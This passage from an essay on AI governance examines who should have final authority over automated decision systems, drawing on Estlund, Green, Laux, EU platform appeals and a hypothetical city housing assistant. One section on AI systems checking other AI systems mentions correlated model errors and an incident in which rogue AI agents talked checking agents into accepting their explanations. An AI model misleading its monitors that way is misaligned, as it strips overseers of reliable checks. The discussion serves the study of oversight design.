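These precautions have not always been enough. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for a report the bank had commissioned, *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw and that employees were afraid to speak up. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of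 interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Beim's interviews and one disputed dismissal show that examiners can become too deferential, but not how often they do. This evidence is still a warning for embedded evaluators, because these examiners had legal powers, public salaries and an employer that the banks did not control. By contrast, if Anthropic withdrew the access it gives METR's staff, they could say so publicly, but no law would require the company to restore it.

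## Who should have the last word

The company that built a mediating system, or the organisation that uses it, usually makes the final decision about it. For example, METR can publish what it finds inside Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether to launch a model. The last word could instead go to a licensed private verifier, the state, the people the system affects, or another AI system.

### Six candidates

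| Candidate | What it can find out | What it stands to gain | By what right it might decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the system, but little about each place that uses it | Sales and reputation | It owns the system |
| Organisation using the system | Local cases and working conditions, but often not the system's internals | Lower costs, shorter queues | Law or contract makes it responsible for the decisions |
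| Licensed private verifier | Whatever its access and skill allow; it can compare several developers | Fees and further work | A licence from the state |
| State | Anything it can compel others to hand over, if its staff can understand it | Votes and savings | Elections and law |
| People affected | What the system does to them, but seldom how or to whom else | Better treatment, perhaps at other people's expense | They live with the results |
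| Another AI system | Patterns in every record it receives | Nothing that anyone has established, but its supplier has a product to sell | None, unless somebody delegates a task to it |

The candidates who know a system best tend to lose the most from a bad finding. Their knowledge is also incomplete. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU's AI Act focuses too much on developers in addressing automation bias, because both a system's design and the context of its use cause that bias. The developer of the housing assistant can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, but the housing office decides how many cases she must close in an hour.

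A private verifier avoids some of these conflicts. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because companies have a poor record of "grading their own homework" in other industries. But a verifier who must decide what a word like "fair" means is making policy as well as measuring. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors in this way.

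The state has the strongest claim to make policy, but it also runs many of the systems that need checking. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government sent the debt notices and gained from the money it recovered. Giving the state the last word therefore helps only if another branch, such as a court or parliament, can overrule the agency that uses the software.

The people affected know things that the others don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, the philosopher John Dewey thought that experts need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are, even if the experts know best how to solve them. A tenant knows that her wall is still wet three weeks after the assistant closed her request. She doesn't know whether the same thing happened to forty other tenants. She also has an interest in her repair coming before theirs, and somebody still has to settle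 such conflicts.

### Why knowing better is not enough

It's tempting to give the last word to whoever would make the best decisions. The philosopher David Estlund thinks this rests on a mistake, which he names in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). The argument he attacks has three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others what should be done.
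3. Those people should therefore rule.

He accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks.

Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise justifies authority only if it is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He argues that being right isn't enough, because otherwise Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. A reasonable view may be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious. The objections of someone who thinks his race should rule others don't count, for example.

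Estlund doubts that any group of supposed experts would pass this test in politics. Highly educated people may share a class background, or some other trait that nobody has thought to measure, which distorts their moral judgement. Estlund doesn't claim that this happens, because a group fails the test if a reasonable person could suspect it.

Competence still matters. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong. It would not if the jurors tossed a coin, even though a coin toss is fair. A trial has authority partly because it tends to reach the right verdict, and because people with very different views can see that it does.

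The argument affects reviewers, ethicists and auditors differently. Suppose a skilled outsider hacked into the housing queue and moved the tenant with the wet wall to the top. He would have no authority to change the queue, even though he was right about the wall. A reviewer may move the request because the city has given her that job. Her skill is a good reason to appoint her, but it doesn't give her that authority by itself.

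The argument counts most strongly against an ethicist who wants her judgement to settle whether need or waiting time comes first. Reasoning well about such a choice doesn't entitle her to make it, as Archard also argued.

An *auditor* only reports whether a system meets published criteria, which seems safer, but setting those criteria is a political choice. In the earlier audit example, a gap of more than two percentage points between fluent and less fluent tenants counted as a failure. A limit of five points would have tolerated more unequal treatment. An auditor can advise on which gaps her sample could detect, but the city council should choose the limit.

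*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund does not rule out every form of government by the knowledgeable. Other critics object that reasonable people also reject democracy, so no government would pass his test.

Estlund has since raised a difficulty himself, in a 2019 draft titled *Epistocratic Paternalism*. Adults may overrule a young child to prevent a serious mistake, so he asks whether a large enough gap in competence could also justify unequal political power. He leaves the question open, but adds that it isn't enough for one side to be more competent, and that the other side probably also has to fall below some threshold of competence.

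That threshold helps divide the work. Most tenants can judge whether need or waiting time should come first, but few could judge whether an auditor has drawn her sample properly. Experts therefore have a much better claim to the last word on methods than on aims.

### Whether people can authorise experts in advance

People often let experts decide things for them, and Estlund does not object. He says a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Tenants could in principle give an auditor or an ethics board the same kind of permission.

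Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that elections already put more competent people in charge, at least where the institutions are well designed. Holding office gives politicians reasons to learn and to choose carefully, and repeated elections help voters keep the better ones. Nobody has to agree beforehand on a test of competence, because every citizen has an equal part in the choice. Landa and Pevnick stress that good institutions could achieve this, and that many existing democracies fall short.

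The reply works for a city council that appoints an auditor, but less well for an "I accept automated processing" box on an application form, because someone who needs a home can't refuse. An authorisation should also specify what the expert may decide and for how long, and people should be able to withdraw it. Even then, tenants may be a minority of the city's voters, and some applicants for a flat live elsewhere and can't vote there.

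Tenants may also be bad at choosing experts. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it corrects people's own unreliability without raising very similar problems. Someone who can't judge an audit may not be able to judge an auditor either. The city could reduce this problem by publishing a simpler measure, such as how many planted faults each auditor found.

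### Green's test: evidence, then public approval

Governments have mostly avoided deciding who has final authority by requiring that a person stay involved. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely.

Green doubts that people can do this job and also argues that the policies protect the wrong people. An agency with a human reviewer can adopt a bad tool and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched his face to a suspect's. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but Green blames the leaders who chose the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

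He proposes that an agency pass two stages before it uses an algorithm for important decisions.

In the first, the agency has to justify the system in writing. Some uses should be banned outright, including, in his view, facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could take over a rule-bound task, such as checking that an application includes every required document, if it has passed rigorous tests. People should keep making decisions that need a lot of judgement, and software should assist them only if research shows that it helps.

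The agency must also show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests testing how well people work with the software, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. Until the agency has evidence, everyone should assume that human oversight doesn't work. The agency also needs a plan to monitor its staff afterwards.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. National agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, which requires agencies to publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

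This proposal meets Estlund's two requirements better than most because it calls for evidence that the arrangement works and then approval from people with an equal say. But a majority can approve a tool that harms a minority. Voters who never claim benefits may be happy with software that wrongly denies them to others. Green admits that good public participation in such decisions remains an open challenge. His bans would protect minorities from the worst uses, but someone would still have to decide what to ban.

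Delay also harms people. Suppose housing staff without the assistant get 4% of 10,000 requests wrong each month, and tests show that staff with the assistant would get 2% wrong. Each month of hearings would then mean 200 avoidable errors. Green doesn't require the same proof from the old procedure, which might never pass his test. But he does point out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make improvements in other ways.

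A council also can't hold a hearing for every update, so it would have to approve limits on what the assistant may do and how often it may be wrong. The office could then change the software within those limits.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Green says a lot about when to allow a system and less about how to appoint the people who watch it. Johann Laux, the legal scholar who later helped write the paper on gates and switches, dealt with this in 2023. He borrowed an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thinks people can trust democratic governments partly because their institutions assume that officials may abuse their power. Laux wants to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He derives six principles:

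- *Justification.* An institution should show that its overseers can do their job, preferably by testing them.
- *Periodical mandates.* Auditors should rotate, so that they have less reason to please a client.
- *Collective decisions.* Several people should decide together, since one person is easier to corrupt and may have an unusual blind spot.
- *Limited powers.* No overseer should control everything, and several bodies with similar technical skill should be able to check one another.
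- *Justiciability and accountability.* People whom a system harms should be able to appeal or sue.
- *Transparency.* The public should learn whether a person is really involved, how well overseers perform, and whether they use AI themselves.

Most of these principles look like common sense, but the details matter. Take collective decisions. Suppose each reviewer at the housing office catches half of the assistant's 200 monthly errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its 9,800 correct decisions. If reviewers make their mistakes independently of one another, the results depend heavily on the voting rule:

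| Reviewers per case | What it takes to overturn a decision | Errors left in place | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One | She objects | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| Two | Either objects | 50 | 579 | 629 |
| Two | Both object | 150 | 9 | 159 |
| Three | At least two object | 100 | 26 | 126 |

Three ordinary reviewers who vote do much better than one, because they seldom make the same wrong override. But they take about 3,000 hours a month, compared with 1,000 for one reviewer. They would also lose much of the advantage if seeing the assistant's answer first led them all to make the same mistakes.

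The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Laux, writing about the draft law, thought a group of two was too small to improve accuracy and suggested adding a third member. Whether two people are enough depends on which errors matter most. Under the Act's rule, either person can stop the action, so many correct matches are rejected but few false ones get through. This is sensible if a false match could lead to an innocent person being jailed.

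Laux acknowledges that his principles can conflict, since rotating auditors reduces their knowledge of a system. Groups can amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them. He expects all the principles to improve incentives but is much less sure about their effect on competence.

He also raises a difficulty for Green's proposal. An agency can test whether oversight prevents injuries because everyone agrees that injuries are bad, but it can't test in the same way whether oversight makes decisions fairer until people agree on what is fair. A report full of measurements could hide that disagreement. This difficulty supports leaving the choice of aims to an elected body.

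The main gap in Laux's scheme is that it gives no order of priority, so an office with money for either a third reviewer or an appeals body gets no help in choosing between them. Laux also wrote primarily about public institutions, where courts and elections already exist. In a private company, somebody would have to create equivalents and stop the company from abolishing them.

### Appeals against platforms

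Green and Laux mostly describe checks that an institution starts. People can also start checks themselves. The largest experiment with this is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users complain to a platform about a removed post or a suspended account, and then take the dispute to a certified body outside the company.

To get certified, a body must be independent of both platforms and users, including financially, and have expertise in the kind of dispute it handles. Its members' pay may not depend on the outcome. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the body's fees even if the platform wins. The user chooses the body, so a body that wants more cases has to attract complainants. This could in principle make it too kind to users, which is the reverse of the usual problem with auditors.

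According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the total at nearly 50 million reversals. Platforms therefore made many mistakes that they could recognise on a second look. The 30% figure can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

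Few disputes go beyond a platform's internal appeals. The Commission reports that outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. That is roughly one for every 20,000 internal appeals, if those appeals arrived at a steady rate. The outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. Reversal rates are hard to compare between bodies. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* notes that the bodies report on different periods, and that one doesn't publish how many final decisions it made.

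Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one of these bodies, which covers six platforms. The body accepts complaints about posts that a platform removed and about harmful posts that it left up. Between November 2024 and August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes. More than 3,300 of them fell within its scope, and it decided about 1,500.

A platform can obstruct the process by withholding evidence. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube gave the centre no content to examine, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. Even when the centre reaches a decision, the platform doesn't have to follow it. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, by the centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), calls the right to outside review revolutionary, a description that fits the law better than its results so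 far.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its own appeals body, the Oversight Board, before the law required one. The board began work in 2020 and reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, but treats its policy advice as non-binding.

Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't cut off the trust's money over a single ruling, but it still decides whether to refill the trust. The same trust gave Appeals Centre Europe its startup grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Meta's money therefore helped create a body that mostly reviews disputes about Meta's platforms. This is a reason to examine the centre's decisions closely, though it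 doesn't show that they favour Meta.

In 2023, users sent the board about 400,000 appeals, and it issued around 50 decisions. It tries to make up for hearing so few cases by choosing ones that reveal a wider fault.

One such case concerned a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. Meta had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Yet Meta left the image in the bank until the board took up the case in 2022. Each successful appeal corrected one removal, but nobody at Meta had used the appeals to find the cause. The board restored the post and advised Meta to act when an image in the bank leads to many successful appeals.

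Meta's Oversight Board has less influence over the company's larger decisions. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily".

### A right to an outside expert

Individual appeals are also weak because a person who complains alone rarely understands the software. German law addresses this in the workplace by letting employees elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

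Since 2021, the law has assumed that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess an AI system, so the council no longer has to prove it. The employer pays the expert, and the council and the employer have to agree on who she is and what her fee will be. But she works for the employees, and they can bring her in before the software causes any harm.

This arrangement combines expert knowledge with a right to decide that comes from the people affected. However, fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, though large companies usually do. The arrangement also protects only employees. If a bank's software monitors its staff and scores its customers, the works council has a say over the monitoring, but the customers have no comparable body. A city could give a tenants' association a similar right to an expert at the city's expense.

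### Who never appeals

Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people already harmed by a decision, and that many have neither the means nor the knowledge to use it. Some don't know where to complain, and Appeals Centre Europe thinks awareness of its work depends partly on how prominently each platform tells users about it. If a feed never shows someone a job advertisement, that person has nothing to appeal against.

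Appeals can therefore give a false picture of who is being harmed. Suppose the housing assistant mishandles 100 requests from tenants who write fluent English and 100 from tenants who don't. If a quarter of the first group appeal but only one in twenty of the second, the office receives 25 appeals from fluent tenants and five from the others. A manager who relied on appeals would conclude that fluent tenants had the bigger problem. To find the other errors, the office has to sample decisions that nobody challenged.

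### Another AI system as the checker

An AI checker can read all 10,000 requests each month before anyone complains, repeat the same test after every update, and check the last case as thoroughly as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check blocked far more of them than people did.

It would be foolish to refuse an AI checker's help merely because it comes from software. Suppose a checker flags 600 of the housing assistant's decisions, including 120 of the assistant's 200 errors. A caseworker can read the 600 in 60 hours, and if she catches half of the errors among them, she corrects 60. If she read 600 decisions chosen at random instead, there would be about 12 errors among them, and she would correct about six.

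The other 80 errors are the problem, because they may be the ones both systems tend to make. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the assistant and its checker both misread requests in uncertain English, the checker will approve the decisions that most need review. Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might hope, because developers often train on similar data.

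A checker can also be too easily persuaded, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found when their AI agents accepted the rogue agents' explanations. Somebody has to test the checker against errors that people found without its help, and repeat the test as the checker and the system it checks change. People should also review a random sample of the decisions it didn't flag.

With those precautions, an AI checker is a good choice for deciding which cases people read first. The city might sometimes trust it to pause an action too, if a wrong pause would do little harm. But even if the checker were right more often than any official, Estlund's question about what makes it boss would still apply. The city could delegate a task to it, but would remain responsible for the result.

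### Who checks the checkers

If an auditor needs checking, so does whoever checks her, and so on. Adding more layers of review doesn't solve this, because each layer usually sees only what the one below passes up. If the housing office gives the auditor incomplete logs, three more people could review her report without noticing that anything was missing.

In the United States, the chain of oversight for financial auditing ends with the people whose savings the audits protect. An oversight board inspects audit firms, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, Congress oversees the commission, and voters elect Congress. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors would be part of a similar chain, because the government would approve its standards.

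Such a chain can still fail in the middle. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The scheme came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it, not through monitoring by a higher layer of oversight.

The alternative is to have several parties check the same thing from different positions. Suppose an auditor, a tenants' expert and a journalist each have a 40% chance of missing a serious fault. If they work independently, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Now suppose half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as logs the office has edited. Each still misses the fault 40% of the time, but all three now miss it about 21% of the time. Having separate sources of evidence therefore matters more than having many checkers.

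If the auditor publishes her test messages and results, people whom nobody appointed can also check her conclusions. A university or a rival supplier, for example, can repeat the test and may find an error. But personal files and details that would help an attacker have to stay private, and for these the best substitute is a second auditor with the same access. Publication also achieves little if nobody reads the results.

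Mutual checks make it harder for one dishonest or mistaken person to hide a fault. They don't remove the need to check the checkers, but a city can achieve this more modest aim.

### Dividing the decisions at the housing office

No candidate has the knowledge, the motives and the right to decide everything about the housing assistant, but each decision can go to whoever is best placed to make it.

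| Decision | Who should make it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this repair urgent? | A caseworker with the full file | The tenant, before an outside body that can bind the office |
| Does need or waiting time come first? | The city council, after hearing tenants and publishing an ethicist's advice | Voters, and the courts if the rule discriminates |
| May the office use the assistant, and for which requests? | The city council, on evidence about the assistant and its reviewers together | Tenants and their expert, at a public hearing |
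| Does the assistant follow the rules? | An auditor whom the council assigns and pays for a fixed term | The office and supplier, on errors of fact; a second auditor, on anything |
| Should the office switch it off today? | The manager on duty | The council, within a few days |
| Is it safe to switch back on? | The council, after the auditor has tested the repair | Tenants, the office and the supplier |
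| How should the supplier fix a fault? | The supplier | The auditor, if the fix fails her test |
| Which cases should people read first? | An AI checker, alongside a random sample | Caseworkers and the auditor |

Switching the assistant off should be easier than switching it back on, because a manager who suspects that it is ranking dangerous repairs too low can't wait for a council meeting. But a shutdown also does harm if it leaves a few staff with 10,000 requests. The office needs enough staff to handle urgent repairs by hand, and they should practise doing so.

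The council is the least comfortable choice in the table because it owns the housing office and may want the savings. It has the best right to set the aims, but it isn't a neutral judge of the results. The auditor should therefore be free to publish her report without the council's permission, and the council should not be able to dismiss her during her term. Courts have to protect tenants whom the majority would willingly neglect.

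The council can refuse to buy the assistant, but it can't make the developer of the underlying general-purpose model open its records or change how it trains the model. Only a national government or the EU could require that. Until one does, the developer has the final say over the part of the system that the city understands least.
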